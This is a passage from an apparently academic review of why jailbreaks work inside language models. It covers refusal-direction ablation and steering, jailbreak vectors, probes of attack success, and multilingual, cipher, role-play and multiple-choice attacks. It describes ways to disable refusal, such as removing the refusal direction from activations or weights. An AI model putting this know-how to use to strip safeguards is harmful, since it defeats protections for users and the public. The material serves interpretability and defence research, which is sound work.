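The barriers also differed between models. Gemma's resistance came mainly from a high fixed barrier and Llama's mainly from the barrier that varies with each random change, while Qwen was in between. So even for a single attack method, an explanation that fits one model may need changing for another. Biroli tested only independent attempts on open models of moderate size, and excluded attacks that adapt to earlier failures, such as optimised text and most rewriting attacks.

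### Scope against risk

The theories with the widest scope tend to make the fewest predictions that could fail, which is the trade-off that Kitcher left unresolved.

| Theory | Jailbreaks covered | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation | All, through two causes | An encoding that still works after thorough safety training in that encoding |
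| Shallow alignment | Those that succeed by changing the opening of the reply | Attacks that work just as well on a model trained to recover from harmful openings |
| Mixture of good and bad sources | Any behaviour that training has not removed completely | Text typical of the bad source that stops shifting the model's behaviour |
| Refusal-escape directions | Those in which the model still interprets the request as harmful | Suppressing the terminal source without reducing success |
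| Trap model | Independent repeated attempts | Wrong forecasts for more attempts or new temperatures |

Most of these theories can be true together. A prefix attack may exploit competing objectives, get past the few tokens that safety training changed, supply text that a badly behaved source would be likely to write, and move the input along an escape direction. These theories describe the same event at different levels, so evidence for one does not count against the others. But even if all four fit this attack, it does not follow that any of them fits every attack.

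Requests written in cipher could help distinguish two of the theories. If all jailbreaks depend on shallow alignment, training a model to recover from harmful openings should also weaken cipher attacks. If ciphers work because safety training did not cover enciphered text, the model may still answer these requests, since it has learned to recover only from harmful text that it recognises. The main experiments by Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used other attacks (prefilling, insertion, optimised text, rewriting and changed sampling settings), so they do not show which prediction is right.

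## Experiments that turn refusal up or down inside a model

Most of the support for the geometric account comes from intervention experiments, in which researchers change a model's hidden states and see whether it starts or stops refusing. These experiments show that refusal is easy to control from inside a model. They are weaker evidence about how jailbreaks work, because most don't use a jailbreak.

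### Removing and adding one direction

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The direction was the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They removed it at every layer and token position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions from a standard test set. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but now they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added the direction at a single layer, the models began to refuse 100 harmless instructions. The amount added equalled the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it was not exaggerated.

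The removal was fairly selective. For example, Llama-3 70B's score on a test of school mathematics went from 91.2% to 90.8%, and scores on general knowledge and science hardly changed. Accuracy dropped consistently on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, though some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

Removing the refusal direction worked much less well on some models when the developer's standard instructions were in place. Arditi and colleagues tested this with a permanent weight change that is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs. After the change, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 requests without its standard instructions, which include safety guidelines, but to only 4.4% with them. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 74.8% without its standard instructions and 79.2%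 with them. So the Llama-2 models could apparently still refuse in some other way without the direction.

### In what sense the direction is necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", meaning that models stop refusing without it and that adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. Both claims can be true even if refusal also depends on other things. Removing a different direction might also stop models from refusing, and adding a different one might also make them refuse.

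Arditi and colleagues' method keeps the best candidate direction and discards the rest, so it would produce one direction even if the model had several. The experiments alone therefore don't support the word "single" in the paper's title. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. They also accept that the direction may represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal.

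"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" includes only one experiment on a jailbreak. It used a nonsense suffix that stopped the smallest Qwen model from refusing, and ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: plain, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The model's activations had a strong component along the refusal direction for both the plain requests and those with random strings. The suffix reduced that component to about the level seen with harmless requests.

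Arditi and colleagues also found that the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction. With the effective suffix in place, these heads drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. This is a good partial explanation of one attack because it links the prompt to the refusal signal. But it covers only one suffix on one small model, and they didn't test whether restoring the signal would bring the refusals back.

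### Many directions that work

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by starting from a random direction and adjusting it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better. They also lowered accuracy on the test of common falsehoods by about 40% less than the difference in means did.

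Wollschläger and colleagues used the same search to look for sets of perpendicular directions in which any mixture without negative weights controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. For example, the cone defined by (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone they found, and report working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. More of the sampled directions failed as the dimension rose, especially in smaller models.

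A cone of refusal directions can appear even when a model uses only one direction. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4 along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), and a harmful request at (4.24, 4.24) scores 6. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4.24), which scores 3, so the model complies. Removing (0, 1) has the same effect. Both directions pass the test for a refusal direction, but only because each overlaps with the diagonal.

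To show that there are several mechanisms, researchers therefore need directions that don't affect one another. Directions at right angles can still interact, because a later layer can use one to compute another. If a hidden state is (4, 3) and the next layer adds half the first number to the second, the second becomes 5. If someone sets the first number to zero beforehand, the second stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction between the difference in means and a refusal direction at right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

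They then set a stricter standard, called representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the hidden states' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. One after another, they found several directions that roughly met this standard and still controlled refusal better than random directions, though each new one tended to be weaker. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together produced more successful jailbreaks, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers gave no such improvement.

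This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has more than one point of control, but weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. The researchers trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by removing the difference-in-means direction, so the search favoured directions that reproduced the effect of that removal. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be. They also required independence only at the last token of the prompt, so the directions could still act through the same later step, when the model chooses the first word of its reply.

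Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could affect one of the independent directions, since a direction that no prompt can affect would be irrelevant to jailbreaks. They optimised nonsense suffixes partly to suppress that direction. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So a jailbreak can act on a direction other than the original one, but the researchers designed these suffixes to do so and didn't test whether ordinary attacks do the same.

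### Directions learned from jailbreaks

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what a model learns when developers train it to refuse jailbreaks. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on harmful requests disguised by several known attacks, mixed with an equal share of harmless requests. The model's average harmfulness score on the attacks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

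They then fitted a rule that predicts each hidden state after training from the one before:

after = *W* × before + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would leave every hidden state as it was and *b* would be zero. Pan and colleagues ranked directions by how much *W* changed hidden states along them. In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all the change under ordinary fine-tuning. The number of important directions peaked around layer 20.

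The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it from layer 25 completely stopped the model from refusing. Several smaller directions responded to features of particular attacks rather than to harm. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and slightly weakened the main direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play attacks, and slightly strengthened it.

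A third small direction responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with a demand for a cheerful opening, as one well-known rewriting attack does. Removing this direction made the model stop refusing that attack, but it continued to refuse the others. Defences against different attack families can therefore have separate parts even when they feed into one main refusal signal. This is half of the evidence that Craver's argument for splitting a category would need. The other half would be a direction whose removal disables only the defence against some other family.

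Pan and colleagues also tried suppressing most of the small directions while leaving the main one alone, and refusals fell. Refusals also fell when another model reworded the prompts to avoid the words that triggered refusal. But rewording moved harmful prompts closer to harmless ones along the main direction, while suppression moved them further away. A theory that explains every loss of refusal by movement towards harmless requests would therefore be wrong about suppression, although that loss came from changing the model's internal activity rather than the prompt.

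These results concern how one model learned to resist attacks. They don't show how the attacks worked before that training, when the model may not have had the small directions.

### Recognising harm and refusing

The suffix experiment seems to conflict with an older result. Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix nearly erased the refusal direction, but they report that other researchers found in 2023 that nonsense suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it.

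Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Zhao's team found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a later token. Their interventions suggested that a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. If so, jailbreaks could work either by preventing the model from recognising harm or by breaking the connection between that recognition and refusal. A defence that repairs the connection would not help with a request that the model never recognised as harmful.

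Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's normal hidden states with its states when they had temporarily switched off the attention components most involved in refusal. With those components off, the remaining difference between harmful and harmless requests gave them a recognition direction. For the refusal direction they used a double difference:

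refusal signal = (harmful, on − off) − (harmless, on − off)

Switching components off changes the hidden states in ways unrelated to refusal, and the second bracket is meant to cancel those changes. If switching them off changes some measurement by 5 for harmful requests and by 1 for harmless ones, the method attributes the difference of 4 to refusal.

The two directions were almost opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. In deep layers, their similarity approached the level expected of random directions. Wu and colleagues treat this as the structural gap that jailbreaks exploit. But Wollschläger's experiments showed that directions at right angles can still influence each other, so the behavioural tests matter more.

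One of these tests used 100 prompts that could be read as either innocent or sinister. The researchers added the recognition direction and counted how often the model took the sinister reading.

| Model | Sinister readings before | Sinister readings after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral | 27 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8 | 96 | 90 |

When recognition was raised, Llama usually responded with dark text and a warning, which fits the idea that recognition and refusal are separate. Mistral and Qwen mostly refused, so the two remained closely connected in those models. Wu and colleagues describe this as a difference between architectures, and it is a serious exception to their general hypothesis. They also amplified recognition up to twentyfold with the refusal components switched off, and the model never refused. This shows that recognition needs those components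 to cause a refusal, but not how reliably it activates them in normal use.

Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests also worked better on some models than others. On one set, Llama's refusals rose from 0% to 96%, but Mistral's reached only 42% and Qwen's 18%. Removing the refusal direction made all three models answer most harmful requests, while removing the recognition direction had a large effect on Mistral and Qwen but a much smaller one on Llama. It therefore seems reasonable to describe recognition and refusal as separate in Llama. In Mistral and Qwen, a jailbreak that hid the harm might be enough to stop the refusal as well.

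### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, sometimes because they lack a needed ability or the question is incomplete. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether all these refusals use the same direction. They divided prompts from four existing collections into 11 kinds. Six involved safety or content rules, two asked for things the model can't do or treated it as a person, two were incomplete or had no determinate answer, and one consisted of harmless requests that sound alarming.

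For each kind of prompt, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They used Gemma 2, Llama 3 and an older Qwen model, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees). The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and alarming-sounding ones were almost at right angles. The differences were not just noise from small samples, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

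The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content rules and another for impossible or unclear requests. When Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety refusals, the effect differed between the two groups. The table gives results for Gemma on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which it had refused before the removal. The middle column compares each kind's direction with one computed from general safety refusals.

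| Kind of request | Similarity to the general safety direction | Still refused after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 0.30 | 45% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% |

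Adding each of the 11 directions to Gemma, at the reported strength, made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions differ mainly in how the model words its refusal. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma explain that it was only an AI, while the one for incomplete requests usually made it say that it didn't understand. These differences were less consistent on Llama and Qwen.

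The directions look similar partly because the push was so strong. Any two directions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. With a weaker push, Gemma refused 94% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones when pushed along the direction for incomplete requests, but it refused every prompt of both kinds when pushed along the crime direction. Some of this gap may arise only because the crime direction needs a weaker push. Still, the claim of a nearly identical trade-off holds best at strengths where the model refuses too much to be useful.

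In the removal experiments, directions derived from a single kind of refusal usually transferred poorly to the other kinds. On Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions turned fewer than 5% of refusals across all kinds into answers, and the best turned 14.1%. Each kind of refusal may have its own mechanism, but the researchers may instead have found poor directions, because the choice of prompts can greatly change the result. Of two directions derived from the same safety dataset, the one from the general safety prompts affected only 1.8% of refusals, while the one from a filtered selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts affected 75.8%.

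Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. In their detailed tables, those figures come from other ways of selecting the prompts, and the simple mixtures removed an average of between 27% and 46%. The kinds probably still share a common component, since several selections transferred broadly, but the main summary overstates how easily mixing the kinds reveals it.

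To look for that component, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then compared the top 1,000 for the 11 kinds. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features. They interpret this as a shared core of refusal features plus a smaller set specific to certain kinds. They also report that about 880 features appeared in all 11 lists, which can't be right if some pairs shared only 731. The overlap is still large, though 10 of the 11 kinds used the same pool of harmless prompts, which could have increased the overlap.

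Steering with the average of just ten top features raised refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, as the original directions did, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. That supports the idea of a shared control. The features' meaning is less clear, because a language model labelled them from the prompts that activated them most, and its labels changed with the data. One feature seemed to detect requests for hateful or defamatory writing in the combined data, but unsupported formats among requests that the model couldn't fulfil.

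The study measured features only at the last token before the reply. Different kinds of refusal could converge there after following different routes through earlier layers and tokens. A shared core at that point is consistent with refusals having a common last step, but it doesn't show whether they reach that step by a common route. The study also didn't compare families of attacks.

### Other languages and forced choices

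Two studies from the second half of 2026 looked at what happens to the refusal direction when ordinary changes to a request stop a model from refusing. Ifebi and colleagues rewrote 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, using plain translation, mixtures of languages, changes of script and repeated machine translation. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in languages with a lot of training data and over 70% in languages with less. These figures include confused, useless replies, because they count any reply that a judging model didn't classify as a refusal.

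Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found that a refusal direction computed in English also controls refusal in other languages. Ifebi and colleagues argue that the direction remains intact but doesn't receive enough input. They treat refusal as a threshold. Suppose a model refuses if a request scores above 4 on the refusal direction, and a harmful request has a harm signal of length 6. If the signal lies at 30 degrees to the refusal direction, the score is 6 × cos 30°, or about 5.2, and the model refuses. At 60 degrees the score is 3, and the model complies even though the harm signal is just as strong.

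The measurements fit this picture reasonably well. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests, even where the model often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, probe performance fell close to chance in late layers, which suggests the model had lost the harm signal itself. However, the paired requests differed only in a harmful phrase, so the probes could have succeeded by detecting particular words. The researchers also didn't raise the refusal score to see whether the refusals returned.

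Ifebi and colleagues propose three routes to failure: a harm signal that doesn't reach the threshold, a harm signal that collapses when the script changes, and, for mixed languages, a disruption in how the model identifies the language. Part of their case is that changing the script worked very well for some languages and almost never for others, while mixing languages worked moderately well across most. But wherever they say which kind of rewriting an internal measurement comes from, it is plain translation, so the evidence for the other two routes is mostly behavioural.

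Multiple-choice questions can also stop a model from refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on questions from a standard test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question was asked both in its original four-option form and as an open question. Even when a model usually refused the open version, it almost always picked a letter in the multiple-choice version. A single letter is much less useful to an attacker than instructions, but getting a model to give one still fits the definition of a jailbreak.

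In Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction at layer 11. The multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless requests. In the multiple-choice versions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while in the open versions the probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11.

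Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention components that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen components in the same layers had little effect. The effect on Qwen was weaker. Choosing a letter therefore does compete with refusing in Llama, but this seems to explain only a small part of the missing refusals.

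Information passes from lower layers to higher ones as a model reads a prompt, so a letter choice that emerges at layers 15 to 18 can't have lowered the refusal score at layer 11. Something about the format must have lowered the score earlier. Epifantsev and colleagues identify the instruction to answer with a letter as the trigger, but how it affects the earlier layers is still unclear. The low refusal score is part of what happens here, but it doesn't explain on its own why the model answers.

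### From a switch to a cause

Researchers may be able to stop a model from refusing by removing one direction from its activations, even if most jailbreaks work in some other way. Similarly, a building's main switch can turn off every light, but when a single light goes out, the usual cause is a failed bulb. The removal experiments delete the direction at every layer and token position, which is a more drastic change than a prompt is likely to make. They show that the direction can be used to control refusal. To show that jailbreaks usually work by affecting this direction, researchers have to measure what successful prompts do to it.

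Only a few such measurements exist so far. The nonsense suffix on the small Qwen model, the suffixes that Wollschläger's team designed for the purpose, and the multiple-choice format on Llama all lowered a refusal signal. These results give some support to the claim of a common last step. But researchers chose these cases because they were convenient to study, and nobody in these experiments restored the signal by the amount the attack had removed.

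A proper test would fix a direction, layer and token position in advance and record the refusal score for four groups of prompts: plain harmful requests, successful jailbreaks, failed attempts from the same attack family, and harmless requests in the same format. The failed attempts would show whether the score separates success from failure. The harmless requests would show whether a story or multiple-choice format lowers the score regardless of what is requested. They would serve as a control, like the random strings in the suffix experiment.

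Researchers would then restore the score of each jailbroken prompt to its value for the plain request and measure how many of the lost refusals come back:

share restored = (refusals after restoring − refusals under attack) / (refusals of plain requests − refusals under attack)

Suppose a model refuses 95% of plain requests but only 15% of the same requests inside a role-play, a drop of 80 points. If restoring the score raises refusals to 75%, it recovers 60 of those 80 points, or 75%, so the drop in the score explains most of the attack's success. If cipher prompts also reduce refusals to 15%, but restoring the score raises refusals only to 35%, it recovers 20 of the 80 points, or 25%, and something else must account for most of their success. As a control, a push of equal size in a random direction should have little effect on refusals.

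Because there are several refusal directions, a negative result is harder to interpret. If a cipher attack suppressed one of Wollschläger's independent directions and left the original one alone, restoring the original would not bring back refusal, even though the attack had worked by suppressing refusal. Before concluding that the attack bypassed refusal altogether, researchers would have to reverse its effect on all the known directions. To check whether attack families also work by the same route, they should separately restore harm recognition at the earlier token where Zhao's team found it.

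## Experiments that compare one kind of attack with another

Researchers can test whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism by applying what they learn from one attack to another. Two teams have done this on a large scale and reached opposite conclusions. One team used each attack to learn a change to the model's hidden states, and that change usually stopped the other attacks too. The other team trained probes to predict which attacks would succeed, but the probes were usually inaccurate on attacks that weren't in their training data.

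### A vector for each attack

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of attack and 352 harmful requests. For each type, they ran a model on the same requests with and without the attack and averaged the difference at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer:

jailbreak vector = average of (hidden state with the attack − hidden state without it)

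The original study used four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) published an expanded conference version under the same title, which added another attack type, three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak, and several checks.

They built vectors only for attacks that worked reasonably often, which left 12 to 14 types on each of the four original models. In the 2024 version, the cosine similarities between these vectors were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and somewhat lower for attacks that ask for an encyclopedia article. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

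Random directions are a weak baseline, so the 2026 version added two control vectors. One came from translating requests into Italian, which rarely worked as an attack, and the other from happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the difference was smaller on MPT.

Even with these controls, the vectors may be similar partly because they all represent extra instructions. Most of the attacks wrap a short question in many such instructions, which translations and happy statements don't do. The collection contained a better control for one attack, which gives the model rules that forbid apologies and refusals. A harmless version of that attack has rules that permit them, and it worked on fewer than 5% of requests on every model. A vector built from the harmless version would have shown how much of the similarity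 comes from the format alone.

### Stopping one attack with another attack's vector

The steering experiment is stronger evidence than the similarities. For each attack type, Ball and colleagues picked 20 successful jailbreaks that they hadn't used to build the vector, so the success rate started at 100%. They scaled the vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time at every token position while the model responded. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked, averaged over the attack types.

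| Model | After subtracting the least effective jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | under 1% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 11% | 71% |

Most of the vectors did better than this, leaving fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks working. The vector from optimised nonsense suffixes stopped every jailbreak it was tried on in the Vicuna and Qwen models. It even stopped the role-play attacks, although a story about an amoral character looks nothing like a string of gibberish.

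Some pairs of attacks had less in common. On Vicuna 13B, the vector from encyclopedia requests stopped all 20 encyclopedia jailbreaks but only 65% of those based on an amoral character, a transfer of 0.65 on the practical test for shared causes. On MPT, a similar vector stopped 45% of the attacks that impose rules about punctuation and word length.

The expanded version reports similar results on the Llama models, where subtracting the vectors left 0% to 18% of jailbreaks working, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector. But only two or three attack types worked well enough on each Llama model to test. Ball and colleagues also tried adding the vectors on the four original models, which produced harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of requests, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. At least part of what the vectors contain therefore makes attacks work.

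The effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen, vectors taken from and applied to an early layer stopped hardly more attacks than a random vector did, while those from the middle layers stopped most of them. Attacks may act on the model in different ways at first and converge in later layers, but the result could also arise because early layers are a bad place to steer, as other steering studies have found.

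The biggest gap is in the choice of attacks. Ball and colleagues left out two standard ciphers, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that need control of the system instructions. They included requests with odd spelling or missing vowels, but computed no vectors for them because they seldom worked. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about encoding attacks, which are the most likely to work by hiding the harm from the model.

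Ball and colleagues also report no test of how models respond to harmless requests after the jailbreak vectors are subtracted, which would show whether subtraction simply makes a model refuse nearly everything. They did show that adding a separate harmfulness vector made models refuse harmless questions. The closest test they report for subtraction is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where it lowered scores by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen.

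Qwen was also the model on which the vectors stopped almost every attack, so some of that success may come from applying them too strongly. A multiple-choice test is a poor check for excessive refusal, because models often pick a letter even when they would refuse the same question in open-ended form.

The strength of the steering is also a problem. The researchers measured each vector at one token but subtracted it at every token, including those in the model's reply, which does more than undo the attack's effect. Some of the steered replies were badly damaged, including one that kept repeating statements about illegality.

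### How much of the effect involves harmfulness

Ball and colleagues suspected that the attacks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they computed a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful questions with innocent rewrites that kept most of the words. On most models, successful jailbreaks were less aligned with this vector than the plain requests.

They then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering experiment. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that still worked.

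| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

On Vicuna 13B, the full vectors beat the random one by 64 points, and removing the harmfulness direction cut that lead to 18 points. So one attack's vector stopped another attack mostly through its component along this direction. On MPT, removing the direction made almost no difference. Either attacks on MPT share something else, or the harmfulness vector was a poor one for that model. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central shared mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one.

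Removing the harmfulness direction hardly changed the similarity between the jailbreak vectors. On the Vicuna models, then, most of that similarity does not explain why the vectors work against each other's attacks. This fits the suspicion that much of the similarity comes from format, and it makes the figures of 0.4 to 0.6 weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The argument for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the steering results.

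It is also unclear whether the harmfulness vector measures harm recognition or refusal. The researchers took it from the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found signs of the coming refusal, and adding it caused refusals. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, successful jailbreaks still scored lower, but the difference was smaller on every model except MPT. Some of what they call harmfulness suppression may therefore be refusal suppression.

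Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much an attack reduces the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeds. If losing the signal explains success, one might expect the attacks that reduce it most to work best. Two of the attacks that reduced it most put the harmful question among unrelated writing tasks. One of these, which asks for poems, succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack that worked on about 96% of requests to Qwen reduced the signal comparatively little.

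This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but not decisively. The researchers averaged the reduction over successful jailbreaks only, so their comparison doesn't show whether failed attempts of the same type left the signal higher. An attack could lower the signal sharply on a few requests and not at all on the rest, which would give it a large average reduction among its successes but a low success rate.

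### Probes tested on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues asked whether the hidden states that predict success for some attacks also predict it for others. Their dataset of 10,800 prompts contains 300 requests, each in its original form and in 35 versions produced by different attack methods.

The study tested three kinds of probe. The simplest was linear and took a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The others were a small neural network and a small transformer, which can pick up more complicated patterns. All three used hidden states averaged over every layer, and they were right at least 70% of the time on attack types seen in training.

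For the harder test, the researchers left one attack type out of the probes' training data and then tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful attacks. Accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70% and often below chance, and only a few probes got above 80%. The more flexible probes had the same trouble as the linear ones. All the probes did consistently better on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

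Accuracy below chance is odd, because a probe that has learned nothing useful about a new attack should be right about half the time on a balanced test. A probe that does worse must be systematically wrong, which can happen in two quite different ways.

A probe trained on familiar attacks can fail on a new one for two reasons. The feature it learned may mean something different in the new attack, or the new attack may shift every score by the same amount. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 0, and on familiar attacks the successes score about 1 and the failures about −1. A new attack adds 3 to every score, so its successes score about 4 and its failures about 2. The probe then predicts success every time. If only 30% of the attempts succeed, it is right 30% of the time, even though it still ranks every success above every failure.

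Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but a measure of how well the probes rank prompts could. If they still ranked prompts correctly, the attacks might well share a feature, and the probes would only need a different cut-off for each attack.

The amount of data also varied a lot between models. On the most resistant Llama model, the best attack succeeded on about 42 of the 300 requests and the median attack on about 6. On the Mistral model, the median attack succeeded on about 78. The researchers balanced their datasets between successes and failures, so they had less data for the resistant models. The Mistral probes may have generalised better because they had more successes to learn from, rather than because the model lacked safety fine-tuning.

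Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to steer the model. They added or subtracted the linear probe's weights as a direction, and for the neural-network probe they adjusted the hidden states gradually until its prediction moved by a set amount. They chose settings that kept general-knowledge test scores roughly the same. On 100 plain harmful requests, steering towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Steering away from it reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. The neural-network probe was the most effective in both directions.

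So the probes had found something that affects compliance and isn't fully linear. But the interventions don't show that different attacks use different features. The researchers trained the probes on all 35 attack methods together and tested the steering on requests with no jailbreak. The steering worked on those requests too, which if anything suggests that the attacks share a way of controlling compliance.

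### How both results could be true

An invented example shows how one attack's vector could stop another attack while a probe failed to generalise between them. Suppose a model computes a refusal score *R* from two quantities, its recognition of harm *H* and a pressure to comply *C*:

*R* = 2*H* − *C*

The model refuses if *R* is above 1. A disguise lowers *H*, while a demand for agreement raises *C*.

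| Prompt | *H* | *C* | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Refuses |
| Disguised request | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Complies |
| Request with a demand for agreement | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Complies |

Adding 0.8 to *R* brings both attacks up to 1.4, so the model refuses both. But if a probe is trained on disguised requests and learns that a low *H* means success, it wrongly predicts that the demand for agreement will fail, because *H* is still 0.9 in that attack. Both attacks end with a fall in *R*, but they cause it in different ways.

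If the hidden state in the example stores *H*, *C* and *R* as three separate numbers, the disguise changes it by (−0.5, 0, −1) and the demand for agreement changes it by (0, 1, −1). These two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.63, which is realistic. Subtracting the disguise's vector from the prompt with the demand for agreement raises *R* from 0.6 to 1.6, and the model refuses.

It also exposes a weak point in the reconciliation. If *R* is stored in the hidden state, the probe could have learned that a low *R* means success, and that rule would have worked on both attacks. But *H* and *R* fall together on disguised requests, so a probe trained only on those requests can't learn which one matters. A probe trained on many attack types should be more likely to find *R*. Kirch and colleagues did train on many types, so anyone who believes in a shared score has to explain why their probes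 didn't find it. Averaging over all the layers may have obscured a signal that is clear in only a few of them.

These numbers show only that the two results are compatible. They are not evidence that real models work this way, and the disagreement has several other possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Why it is plausible | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors raise refusal in general | The vectors worked best on Qwen, which lost 16 points on the knowledge test | Subtract the vectors from harmless requests |
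| The probes needed a new cut-off for each attack | Accuracy was often below chance | Measure how well they rank successes above failures |
| The probes had too few successes to learn from | They did best on the model with the most successes | Train on equal numbers of successes for every model |
| The studies used different attacks | The vector study left out two standard ciphers, while the probe dataset included encodings | Run both methods on the same attacks |
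| The studies used different models | The vector study relied mainly on easily jailbroken models, and the probes did best on one of those | Run both methods on the same models |
| The probes had a harder task | They had to separate successes from failures, while the vectors compared attacked requests with plain ones | Build vectors from successes and failures of the same attack |

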